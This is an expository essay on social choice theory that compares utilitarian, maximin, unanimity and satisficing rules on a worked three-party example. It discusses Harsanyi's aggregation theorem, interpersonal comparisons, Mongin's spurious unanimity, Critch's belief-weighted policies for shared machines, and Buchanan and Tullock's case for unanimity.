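# Unanimity, maximin and satisficing rules compared with utilitarian aggregation

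## The rules and one example that separates them

Social choice theory is the study of how a group reaches one decision when its members want different things. One rule it covers is utilitarian aggregation, under which the group adds up the benefits to everyone and takes the option with the largest total. Under maximin, the group takes the option in which the worst-off member does best. Under unanimity, it leaves things as they are until everyone agrees to a change. Under satisficing, it accepts any option that everyone finds good enough.

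### Options, utilities and the Pareto frontier

A party is a person or group whose preferences count in the choice, and an option is an outcome or policy the parties can choose. The status quo is the option that stays in force if they adopt no other. A party's utility for an option is a number for how good the option is for that party, with higher numbers for options the party prefers more.

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, must choose one of five options. They might be towns choosing a plan for a river they share. One option, S, is the status quo.

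| Option | A | B | C | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| P | 100 | 100 | 10 | 210 | 10 |
| Q | 55 | 55 | 50 | 160 | 50 |
| R | 90 | 70 | 42 | 202 | 42 |
| T | 30 | 65 | 65 | 160 | 30 |

These five are the only options. If A and B could pay C to put up with P, that bargain would be a sixth option with its own row.

A change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off is a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from S to Q or R is a Pareto improvement. Moving from S to P is not, because C falls from 40 to 10, and neither is moving from S to T, because A loses ten points. The Pareto frontier consists of the options from which no Pareto improvement is possible, so any further gain for one party means a loss for another. P, Q, R and T all lie on it, since in any pair of them each option has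 at least one party who prefers it, while S lies inside it because Q and R are Pareto improvements on S.

*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) warns against assuming that a move to the frontier is an improvement for everyone. Being on the frontier is a property of a situation, whereas being a Pareto improvement is a property of a change. A group can therefore harm someone by moving from a point inside the frontier to a point on it, as it would by moving from S to P or T. The frontier separates efficient options from inefficient ones, but no point on it is more efficient than the others, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which to choose.

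### The four rules

Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of party i under option x.

- The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), where wᵢ is the weight of party i. All weights are 1 here, and P wins with 210. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that leads to a weighted sum of this kind from conditions on rational choice under risk.
- Maximin picks the option with the largest minᵢ uᵢ(x), the utility of whoever does worst. That is Q, with 50. Leximin is the same rule with a tie-break: if two options are level for the worst-off party, the second-worst-off decides, then the third, and so on.
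- The unanimity rule lets x replace S only if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(S) for every i, on the assumption that a party who loses nothing consents. Only Q and R pass.
- A satisficing rule accepts x if uᵢ(x) ≥ kᵢ for every i, where kᵢ is a threshold for party i. With a threshold of 45 for everyone, the acceptable set contains Q alone.

The last formula comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which is mainly about how people with limited knowledge and computing power make decisions. Simon included group decisions among the cases where ordinary maximizing fails, because members' preferences may differ, leaving no single scale to maximize. He replaced the scale with a list of payoffs, one for each member, and called the list satisfactory if each payoff reached its threshold.

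The rules disagree about R, which comes within eight points of the highest total and makes nobody worse off than the status quo. The utilitarian rule still ranks P above R, because moving from R to P gives A and B another 40 points between them and takes only 32 from C. Maximin ranks Q above R, although A and B would lose 50 points between them for C to gain eight. (Bargaining theory has rules that fall between these two, such as the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains.) The unanimity rule permits R because C gains two points. The satisficing threshold of 45 excludes R by three points, so a threshold of 42 would admit it.

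Lowering the threshold to 40 makes the acceptable set S, Q and R, the same set the unanimity rule allows if staying put counts as an option. The unanimity rule is in effect a satisficing rule that sets each party's threshold at what the party already has. The two rules differ in substance only when someone argues for a threshold on other grounds, such as that 40 is too little for anyone to live on or that a party's present share is more than it needs.

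### Levels, differences and thresholds

So far we have read all fifteen numbers in the table as if they measured the same thing. Some of the rules depend heavily on that assumption, and others hardly at all.

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most, so he compares utility differences, meaning how much the concert would add to each friend's utility. He doesn't need to know which friend is better off overall, which would be a comparison of utility levels. Both are interpersonal comparisons, judgments that one party's gain or level of utility is larger than another's. Harsanyi points out that the utilitarian sum requires comparing differences, while maximin requires comparing levels.

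The table confirms his point. If we add 70 to every number in C's column, which only changes the zero point of C's scale, every total rises by 70 and P still comes first. But the lowest utility under P is now 80, against 70 under R and 55 under Q, so the maximin choice changes from Q to P. If we instead replace every number in the original table with its square root, the order of the fifteen entries stays the same, and so does the maximin choice, but R now has the highest total, about 24.3 against 23.2 for P.

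Comparing differences in utility between parties makes sense only if those differences mean something for a single party. An ordinal utility function records only the order of the options, while a cardinal one also records the size of the steps between them. Choices among outcomes that are certain reveal only the order, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices among gambles can reveal the sizes too. For party A, the step from S to R is worth 50 and the step from Q to P is worth 45. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, A will prefer an even chance of R or Q (72.5 on average) to an even chance of P or S (70). Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that numbers obtained this way reflect an attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected this objection.

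The unanimity rule needs much less information, only how each party ranks each option against S. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change what the rule permits, as long as their order stays the same. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, explain why this appeals to economists who refuse to compare one person's utility with another's. However, the rule gives no verdict on changes about which people disagree, so an economist who stops at Pareto improvements neither endorses moving to P nor holds that it would be wrong.

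A satisficing rule needs one fixed point on each party's scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a judgment that someone is above, at or below such a point a zero comparison. Its example is a head-count rule, a relative of simple poverty measures, which ranks options by how many people fall below the line. An option is in the acceptable set when that count is zero. If each party names its own threshold, nobody has to compare parties. A common threshold of 45 is more demanding, because it treats the parties alike only if 45 means the same for A as for C.

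These differences in information matter because of Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951. Arrow considered a group that has at least three options and knows only how each party ranks them. He wanted a method that turns every combination of rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking. The method also had to follow any strict preference that everyone shares, settle each pair of options by the parties' rankings of that pair alone, and make no party a dictator. He proved that no such method exists. Being able to compare the parties' levels, differences or zero points is enough to escape the theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives maximin, the utilitarian sum and the head-count rule as the respective examples.

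Economists also disagree about whether anyone can compare utility between people. Lionel Robbins attacked such comparisons in the 1930s, and *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes his followers as holding that every mind is inscrutable to every other. Arrow thought the comparisons had no meaning. Harsanyi replied that people make them constantly and often get them wrong, especially across cultures, but that a judgment has to mean something before it can be mistaken. He granted that when people claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. Comparisons are hard to justify if the numbers measure private feeling, and easier if they measure resources or the ability to do certain things.

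If we refuse all interpersonal comparisons of well-being, every Pareto-efficient outcome is equally desirable, according to Pivato (2009) in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. P, Q, R and T would then be on a par, and C's 10 under P would not count against P. Pivato instead allows rough comparisons, which rank some pairs of conditions and leave others unranked. He finds that even very weak assumptions of this sort can considerably narrow the set of candidate outcomes.

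Comparing levels of well-being is also harder to separate from comparing differences than textbooks suggest. Suppose A is exactly as well off under one option as C is under another, and the same holds for a second pair of options. Then the difference in well-being between A's two options must equal the difference between C's two. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparable levels must also accept comparable differences. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* goes further and argues that, under very general conditions, comparable levels alone are enough. If that is right, a defender of maximin cannot reject adding up utilities merely by saying that utility differences can't be compared across people.

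### A veto and a shared preference

The word "unanimity" covers two ideas. Under the unanimity rule, any party can veto a change. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers x to y, the group must rank x above y. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes a weak version of the principle, which applies only when every preference is strict, from a strong one. The strong version also ranks x above y when at least one party strictly prefers x and the rest are indifferent, and it makes the group indifferent when everyone is.

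In the example, the Pareto principle settles two of the ten possible pairs, ranking Q above S and R above S. A group that maximizes the sum with positive weights always respects such rankings, because an option that everyone prefers has the larger total. The group still adopts P over C's objection, so accepting the Pareto principle gives C no protection.

The veto also protects only the option that happens to be the status quo. If T is the status quo instead of S, no other option can replace it, because C prefers T to everything else. The two verdicts of the Pareto principle do not change. One could try to spread the veto evenly by declaring two options tied whenever the parties disagree about them, which social choice theorists call the Pareto extension rule. But S then ties with T and T ties with Q, while Q ranks above S, so the group's ranking is inconsistent.

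Mongin adds that consent differs from preference. Voters can elect a candidate unanimously even though some of them prefer a rival and vote strategically. Such a result has the authority of a democratic decision, but the Pareto principle does not apply to it because the voters did not all prefer the winner. Preference also differs from welfare. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him on the whole. The table uses a single number for both a party's preference and its welfare, so it does not show this difference.

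Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish unanimity as a test from unanimity as a rule. An economist who believes a reform would benefit everyone can treat unanimous support as the evidence for that belief. This does not mean the group should require unanimous support for everything it does. Reaching full agreement takes time and bargaining, so a person who expects to win some votes and lose others may reasonably prefer a less demanding rule.

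### Choosing and permitting

The sum and maximin rules rank all the options and pick the top one, unless there is a tie, such as the one between Q and T, which both total 160. The unanimity and satisficing rules only mark options as permitted, and there may be several. Simon compares a satisficer to a chess player who looks for a "good" move rather than the "best" one. He also borrows a distinction from linear programming, the planning of production within fixed limits, where a feasible plan respects the limits and an optimal plan is the best feasible one.

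A rule that only permits options therefore needs a second step to choose among them. The parties could maximize the sum among the options that nobody vetoes, which would give them R, or apply maximin to the same options and get Q. They could also take the first permitted option proposed, in which case the order of proposals decides the outcome. If R comes first and becomes the new status quo, A and B will veto a later move to Q. If Q comes first, C will veto a later move to R. Satisficing may also leave no acceptable option, as happens here once the common threshold reaches 51. Unanimity avoids this problem because the group keeps S when no proposal wins everyone's consent.

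## The case for adding up utilities, and its conditions

Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gave no argument for adding them rather than combining them in some other way, and that John Stuart Mill offered little more. Harsanyi supplied two arguments in the 1950s. One derives a weighted sum from conditions that don't mention adding. The other is based on what a person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone in the group.

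### From shared preferences to a weighted sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved his aggregation theorem. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises.

1. Each party maximizes expected utility, which is the average of its utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
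2. The group also maximizes the expected value of some utility function of its own.
3. The strong version of the Pareto principle, which covers indifference as well as preference, holds for lotteries.

The group's utility therefore has the form W(x) = Σ aᵢuᵢ(x) + b, with a positive weight aᵢ for each party. The constant b does not affect the ranking.

Maximizing expected utility requires a complete and consistent ranking. It also requires independence, meaning that someone who prefers x to y must prefer an even chance of x or z to an even chance of y or z, whatever z is. Harsanyi defended these requirements in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argued that people who ask what serves the common interest should be at least as rational as they are when looking after themselves. He called the Pareto premise "a very weak and hardly objectionable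 moral postulate".

The proof goes roughly as follows. If two lotteries give each party the same expected utility, every party is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the parties' expected utilities. If a lottery gives an even chance of x or y, each party's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for x and y, and the same is true of the group. At other odds, the expected utilities are averages weighted by those odds. A function with this property must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive because the group must prefer a change that helps one party and leaves the others where they were. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but others later proved the result in several different ways.

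The only premise that connects the group's preferences to its members' preferences is a unanimity condition, but the theorem also settles cases in which members disagree, such as the choice between P and R, once someone supplies the weights. Agreement about some lotteries, together with consistency, determines how the group ranks all the others.

The premises also exclude maximin. A fair coin toss between R and T gives A, B and C expected utilities of 60, 67.5 and 53.5, so all three prefer it to Q, which gives them 55, 55 and 50. If the group treats the lowest utility in each outcome as its own utility and maximizes the expected value of that, the coin toss scores 36, the average of 42 and 30, while Q scores 50. The group then picks Q, although all three parties prefer the coin toss. If the group instead works out each party's expected utility first and then takes the lowest, the coin toss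 scores 53.5 and beats Q. But this group also prefers Q to R and Q to T. A group that maximizes expected utility cannot have all these preferences, because it would value the coin toss at the average of its utilities for R and T, both of which are lower than its utility for Q.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had published a separate argument two years earlier, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). His later essay illustrates it with a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. That preference may be reasonable, but it is not a moral judgment. It would be one if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of ending up in each social position. He can know his position, so long as he does his best to disregard it.

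With n positions, each has probability 1/n, so a person who maximizes expected utility will choose the system with the highest average utility, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. In the example with three parties, P has an average of 70 and R about 67.3, so this person picks P and accepts a one-in-three chance of a utility of 10. Average and total utility can rank policies differently only when a policy changes the number of people, and in those cases Harsanyi preferred the average.

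This argument delivers equal weights, which the aggregation theorem does not. To get them from the theorem, Harsanyi had to add a further axiom, that the group's utility treats all the parties symmetrically. The equal-chance argument in turn needs an assumption that the theorem can do without. The person choosing has to put A's life and C's life on one scale, and Harsanyi thought people do this by imagining themselves with someone else's tastes, education and circumstances. They can go wrong, for example by judging a fish lover's pleasure in fish by their own dislike of it. (John Rawls later used a very similar thought experiment to argue for maximin, which Harsanyi attacked.)

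### Fairness and the toss of a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group maximizes expected utility. Suppose two people have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to the first and giving it to the second are equally good. By independence, tossing a coin is as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance. Someone who agrees with him must give up the weighted sum but can keep the Pareto principle, since the two people disagree about whether to toss.

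Harsanyi doubted that randomizing makes a choice fairer. He replied in 1975 that even if it did, an explicit lottery would be unnecessary, because the great lottery of life has already given everyone an equal chance of being born into each position. This is a weak answer for a group whose members know who they are, because an equal chance before birth can't compensate the person who goes without the medicine.

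Another reply describes the outcomes more finely. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over, and if the second person minds being passed over, that belongs in the second person's utility. Tossing a coin then ranks higher, and the premises still hold. But the theorem then excludes less than it seemed to, since a critic can write other moral concerns into the utilities in the same way. Diamond's preference for tosses also creates a difficulty once the coin has landed in favour of the first person. The group must then choose between handing over the medicine and tossing again, and the same preference seems to favour tossing again. To avoid this, the group has to let its judgment depend on the toss it has already held.

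Another objection is to the Pareto premise. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 100 and which gets 0. This gamble is worth 50 to each of them, so both prefer it to a certain 49 each. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may still prefer the certain 49, because the gamble is sure to leave one person with 0. Greaves accepts that this gives egalitarians a principled reason to reject the premise. The same reasoning is also the best defence of a group that picks Q over the coin toss between R and T, because Q guarantees everyone 50, while the toss always leaves somebody with 42 or less.

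*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group maximizes expected utility and violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility stays close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

If the premises are all true, the theorem yields a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices among gambles, but utilitarians wanted to add up well-being. Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that nothing in the theorem shows the two to be the same, and John Weymark developed the point in 1991. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal 2015) reports that John Broome, who replied to the objection, called it the standard objection to Harsanyi.

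Suppose the numbers in the original table measure the three parties' well-being, and each party is cautious enough that its von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of those numbers. Each would then prefer a certain 36, with a utility of 6, to an even chance of 100 or 0, with an expected utility of 5. With equal weights, the theorem supports adding the square roots, which ranks R above P, whereas adding well-being ranks P above R. A group that maximized expected total well-being would also impose the gamble on all three parties, because its average is 50, even though each of them prefers the certain 36. Summing well-being therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle if people are cautious about their own well-being.

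Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" already named a definite quantity that he failed to capture. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but their use of the word did not settle how much better. Choices among gambles offer one way to settle this. On her account, Harsanyi first made the utilitarian claim precise and then asked whether it was true, and the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about the meaning of a word. Daskal's notes also mention a defence that Weymark himself suggested and Mathias Risse developed. It starts from an account of well-being that doesn't rely on people's actual preferences, such as one based on idealized desires.

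Greaves's reply succeeds only if nothing else fixes the size of the steps. If the parties are hospitals and the numbers are years of healthy life, the steps have a size before anyone gambles, so Sen's question still needs an answer. Whether the total counts as "welfare" matters less to parties who only want a consistent joint policy, but they still have to agree on the weights.

### Choosing the scale

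A party's choices among gambles don't determine the unit or the zero point of its utility scale. If we triple all of C's numbers, they still describe the same preferences and choices.

| Option | A | B | C, tripled | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 40 | 40 | 120 | 200 | 40 |
| P | 100 | 100 | 30 | 230 | 30 |
| Q | 55 | 55 | 150 | 260 | 55 |
| R | 90 | 70 | 126 | 286 | 70 |
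| T | 30 | 65 | 195 | 290 | 30 |

The sum now picks T instead of P, and maximin picks R instead of Q. The unanimity rule still permits only Q and R. Under a satisficing rule, the effect depends on who sets the threshold. If C sets a threshold on its own scale, the threshold triples along with C's utilities and the acceptable set stays the same. A common threshold of 45, which used to admit only Q, now also admits R.

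Tripling C's numbers has the same effect on the sum as giving C a weight of 3, so Harsanyi's symmetry axiom can't produce equal treatment by itself, because "equal weights" has no meaning until someone defines one unit of utility for each party. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which can't guarantee equal weights without attaching cardinal meaning to the utility scales.

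One remedy, relative utilitarianism, gives each party's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1 before adding. On the original table this picks P, with a total of 2 against about 1.94 for R. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Adding a sixth option that gives A −100 and gives B and C 50 each changes the winner from P to T, even though the new option is nobody's favourite and comes last in the new totals. This happens because the new option stretches A's scale, which shrinks the differences between A's other options. A party could exploit this by insisting that the group keep considering a dreadful option.

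### Weights and the frontier

Changing the weights can do more than decide between nearly tied options. A graph can show a choice that affects two parties, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis, B's on the vertical axis, and a dot for each option. If the parties may draw lots, they can also reach any point on a straight line between two dots. The region they can reach is then convex, meaning it has no dents, and its upper right edge is the Pareto frontier.

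If you lay a ruler across the drawing so that it slopes down from left to right, then slide it up and to the right without changing its slope, the last point it touches in the region has the largest weighted sum. The steeper the ruler, the larger the weight on A relative to B. As the slope goes from flat to steep, these last points cover the whole frontier, so every efficient option, including the one maximin selects, maximizes some weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves this for an agent that chooses a policy (a plan for what to do after each thing it might observe), provided it can pick among policies at random before it starts.

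Without lotteries, the claim can fail. If only the five original options are available, Q is on the frontier, but no set of weights gives it the largest weighted sum. The coin toss between R and T is better for everyone than Q, so R or T has a larger weighted sum than Q whatever the weights are. In the drawing, Q sits in a dent in the frontier that the ruler doesn't reach.

Once the parties may draw lots, maximin no longer selects Q either. It selects a lottery with about a 42% chance of R and a 58% chance of T, which gives A and C 55.3 each and B about 67. With weights of 7, 8 and 20 for A, B and C, R and T tie at 2,030, ahead of Q at 1,825 and P at 1,700. Every lottery between R and T also ties with them, so the maximin lottery is only one of many winners under these weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) treats this as a practical limitation, because where the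 frontier has a flat face, the weights narrow the choice only to that face, and the parties need something more to settle on a point.

The sum and maximin therefore differ largely in where the weights come from. A utilitarian sets them before seeing the options, based on what each party's units are worth. Maximin has no weights, and those that would reproduce its choice change with the options. Unanimity and satisficing differ from both rules because they can leave the group at S, which would not have the highest weighted sum under any set of positive weights.

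### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the probabilities. Parties deciding on a new technology or a treaty usually have to rely on their own estimates, which differ. The Pareto principle then covers cases in which people want the same thing for opposite reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

In Mongin's example, an organization offers to pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming and its rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to pour in and replace a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect very little traffic, enough to add some convenience without disrupting a way of life they treasure. Everyone prefers the bridge, but the two groups disagree about what it will do and about what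 would be good, and at most one of them has the facts right. Mongin concludes that the organization should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

He had also proved an impossibility theorem for such cases. Suppose the parties have different probabilities and different utilities, and that each party maximizes its own expected utility, as does the group, using its own probabilities and utilities. If the group must follow every strict preference that all the parties share, it has to adopt either one party's probabilities or one party's utilities. Under the strong version of the Pareto principle, no such group ranking exists. Most writers keep the requirement that the group be rational and give up the Pareto principle.

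One could instead keep the principle only where the parties agree about both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. Mongin showed that this restores a non-dictatorial rule, but he did not think it went far enough, because even a shared judgment of probability can mislead. Suppose two people each privately draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, and then put it back. Each reports that the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd than even, which only someone who had drawn a white ball would think. An observer who hears both reports can infer that both people drew white, so the total is even, contrary to what they both believe. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) instead uses events to which everyone assigns nearly the same probability.

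### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Critch considered the same difficulty from the parties' point of view. He imagined two nations, or a couple buying a household robot, who must agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both. If the policy doesn't appeal to them, each may build or buy its own machine, which could lead to an arms race if the parties are nations. So he asked which policies are efficient when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

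Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, although it will leave one of them with no cake.

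A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the cake if Alice's share of the weight is below one third, splits the cake if her share is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the cake if her share is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20. The bet is ruled out because, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes, Harsanyi's theorem applies the same weights in every state and under every policy.

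Critch proved that an efficient policy must instead multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed. It must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for a split, so she gets it. If they had instead given red probabilities of 60% and 40%, her weight would have risen only to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. Both would have wanted the split too, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each. When the parties hold the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the policy follows Harsanyi's formula.

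By Mongin's standard, the agreement between Alice and Bob is spurious. Whatever odds a person assigns, they will expect the bet to produce 30 in total and the split 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain more from the bet only because they disagree about the odds. Whether that counts against the bet depends on the purpose of the rule. An outsider who wants the two to fare well has good reason to split the cake, but someone drafting a contract that both must sign has to consider what they expect when they sign, and the bet is the more attractive offer. The same choice arises with the other rules. The bet meets a guarantee of at least 15 for each party if the guarantee applies to expected utility, but is certain to break it if the guarantee applies to what they end up with.

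The loser may also regret the deal while the agent is still running. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that its moves fail a fifth of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the first failure reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had ruled failures out. The losing party's expected reward, estimated from 100 simulated runs at each step, fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2 in the first case and immediately after the failure in the second. Desai and colleagues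 note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

Critch regarded efficiency as an incomplete standard for a shared machine. A policy that serves only one party is also efficient, but a party that can do better alone will not agree to it. His result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she may want to trade for the information, perhaps by giving up some of her weight. Each party may also have a reason to misreport its beliefs and utilities, because the weights depend on the stated beliefs and the machine's choices depend on the stated utilities.

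## Unanimity: protection for each party and power for the status quo

A party that can do better alone will not agree to a joint policy, however high the policy's total utility. One remedy is to give every party a veto. In the example with options S, P, Q, R and T, C can then block P, under which its utility would fall from 40 to 10. The veto also prevents A and B from gaining 60 points each.

### The cost of being overruled and the cost of deciding

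The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for something close to unanimity in an 1896 essay on just taxation. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and to adopt the two only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed. If an item is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost will leave every taxpayer better off. If nobody can find one, that is a reason to doubt the item is worth the money.

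James Buchanan translated the essay into English and, with Gordon Tullock, built on it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group before knowing what will be proposed or which side she will be on. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* sets out the two costs she has to weigh. Let k be the number of people, out of n, whose consent a proposal needs.

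- External costs, E(k), are the losses she can expect from decisions that go against her interests. They are highest if any one person can act for the whole group. They fall as k rises and reach zero at k = n, because she can then block anything that would harm her.
- Decision costs, D(k), are the time and effort that go into reaching agreement. They are lowest when one person decides and highest under unanimity, because each person can then withhold consent to extract concessions.

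She chooses the k with the lowest E(k) + D(k). If reaching a decision took no time or effort, she would always choose n. Because it does, she will accept a smaller k for many questions. Neither curve has any special feature at a bare majority. She may still want a large majority for decisions that could seriously harm her, such as tax increases, and unanimity for changes to the constitution.

*The Rule of Unanimity* illustrates external costs with an oil field whose many owners each drain oil the others could have pumped. An owner with newer equipment than most will welcome a collective limit on drilling, but a majority of the others may set quotas that suit them better than her. She would then bear a smaller cost, imposed by the majority instead of her neighbours' unrestricted drilling, and only a veto would remove it completely.

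Buchanan and Tullock distinguish choosing a voting rule from the decisions a group later makes under it. People can agree unanimously to decide some things without unanimity. Each member compares what she expects to gain when she is on the winning side with what she expects to lose when she is outvoted, over a long run of decisions, and doesn't need to compare her utility with anyone else's. This works only if she can't foresee which side she will be on. If C knows that P is next on the agenda, it will insist on a veto. Buchanan thought that rules meant to last for decades come close to meeting this condition, because few people can predict how such a rule will affect them.

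The economist Joel Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity blocks projects that bring large benefits to a majority at a small cost to a minority. P is such a project. Miller and Vanberg reply that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can compensate the losers. If A and B can transfer utility to C point for point, they could adopt P and give C a total of 40 points, leaving the three with 80, 80 and 50. Everyone would consent, since each would have more than the 40 it gets under S. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, explain why Buchanan insisted that the winners actually pay. He thought that only the losers could know what would compensate them, so an outsider's estimate remains a guess until they accept the offer.

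This reply fails if the parties can't pay each other, or if C would lose something that payment can't replace. Even if they can, they have to agree on the amount. P is worth 90 points more than S in total, and C could demand as much as 120 points for its consent, which would leave A and B with the 40 each they already have. Such bargaining is why Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to be so high under unanimity.

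### Vetoes and majority cycles

Unanimity has a formal advantage over majority rule, which can return a group to an option it has already replaced. Suppose one party ranks x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so a majority always prefers to replace whichever option is in force. This can't happen when every party has a veto, because if everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone prefers x to z. A series of changes that everyone prefers therefore never leads back to its starting point.

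However, the group then often has no view. With the rankings just given, it can't place any of the three options above another. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this is hard to avoid. He kept Arrow's other conditions but required less consistency in the group's ranking. If the group ranks x above y and y above z, it must still rank x above z, but ties need not carry over in this way. This allows the Pareto extension rule, which treats any disagreement as a tie. Gibbard proved that every method that meets these conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of parties who can settle any question when they agree, and each of whom can stop the group from ranking an option above one that they prefer.

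For the main step of the proof, suppose A and B can settle any question on which they agree, and so can B and C. Let A rank z above x above y, let B rank x above y above z, and let C rank y above z above x. A and B both put x above y, and B and C both put y above z, so the group must rank x above z, although only B does. Under Arrow's conditions, B's power to prevail against the other two extends from this pair of options to all pairs. So a rule under which any two of three parties can decide does not meet Gibbard's conditions.

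A group of three has only three ways to meet them. One party can be a dictator, two can share power while the third has none, or all three can have a veto. If the group wants to treat its members alike, only the universal veto is left, along with all the ties it produces. (Some rules instead give each coalition a blocking power proportional to its size, but they narrow down a list of options without ranking every pair.)

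### How the status quo gains power

Under the unanimity rule, the outcome depends on where the group starts. From S it can move to Q or R, whichever is proposed first, but never to P, which has the largest sum. A gets 90 if the first proposal is R and 55 if it is Q, so whoever makes that proposal has a good deal of influence. A group that starts at any of the other four options stays there, because all four lie on the Pareto frontier. The rule protects C's 40 points when the group starts at S, but if the group started at P, it would equally protect A's and B's 100 points at C's expense.

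Agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. If each party independently approves a change with probability 0.95, ten parties will all approve it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a hundred parties only about 0.6% of the time. For a hundred parties to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to approve with a probability of about 99.3%. In real groups, agreement can be more likely than this, because parties with similar interests tend to approve the same proposals and a proposer can change the terms to win over doubters, but it can also be less likely if some parties refuse as a bargaining tactic.

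Munger and Vanberg divide the complaint about the status quo into two. First, unanimity treats options unequally, because the status quo needs only one supporter to survive while any other option needs everyone's support. Second, it treats parties unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on the rest. On the first complaint, Kenneth May proved in a 1952 paper that, when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats the options alike, treats the voters alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

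Any rule that requires more than a majority fails this test. Suppose a reform needs two thirds of the vote, and three of five voters want it while two support the status quo. The status quo wins with two supporters. If all five voters then reverse their preferences, the reform has two supporters, so a rule that treated the options alike would adopt it, but the two-thirds rule keeps the status quo.

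### When majority rule does better

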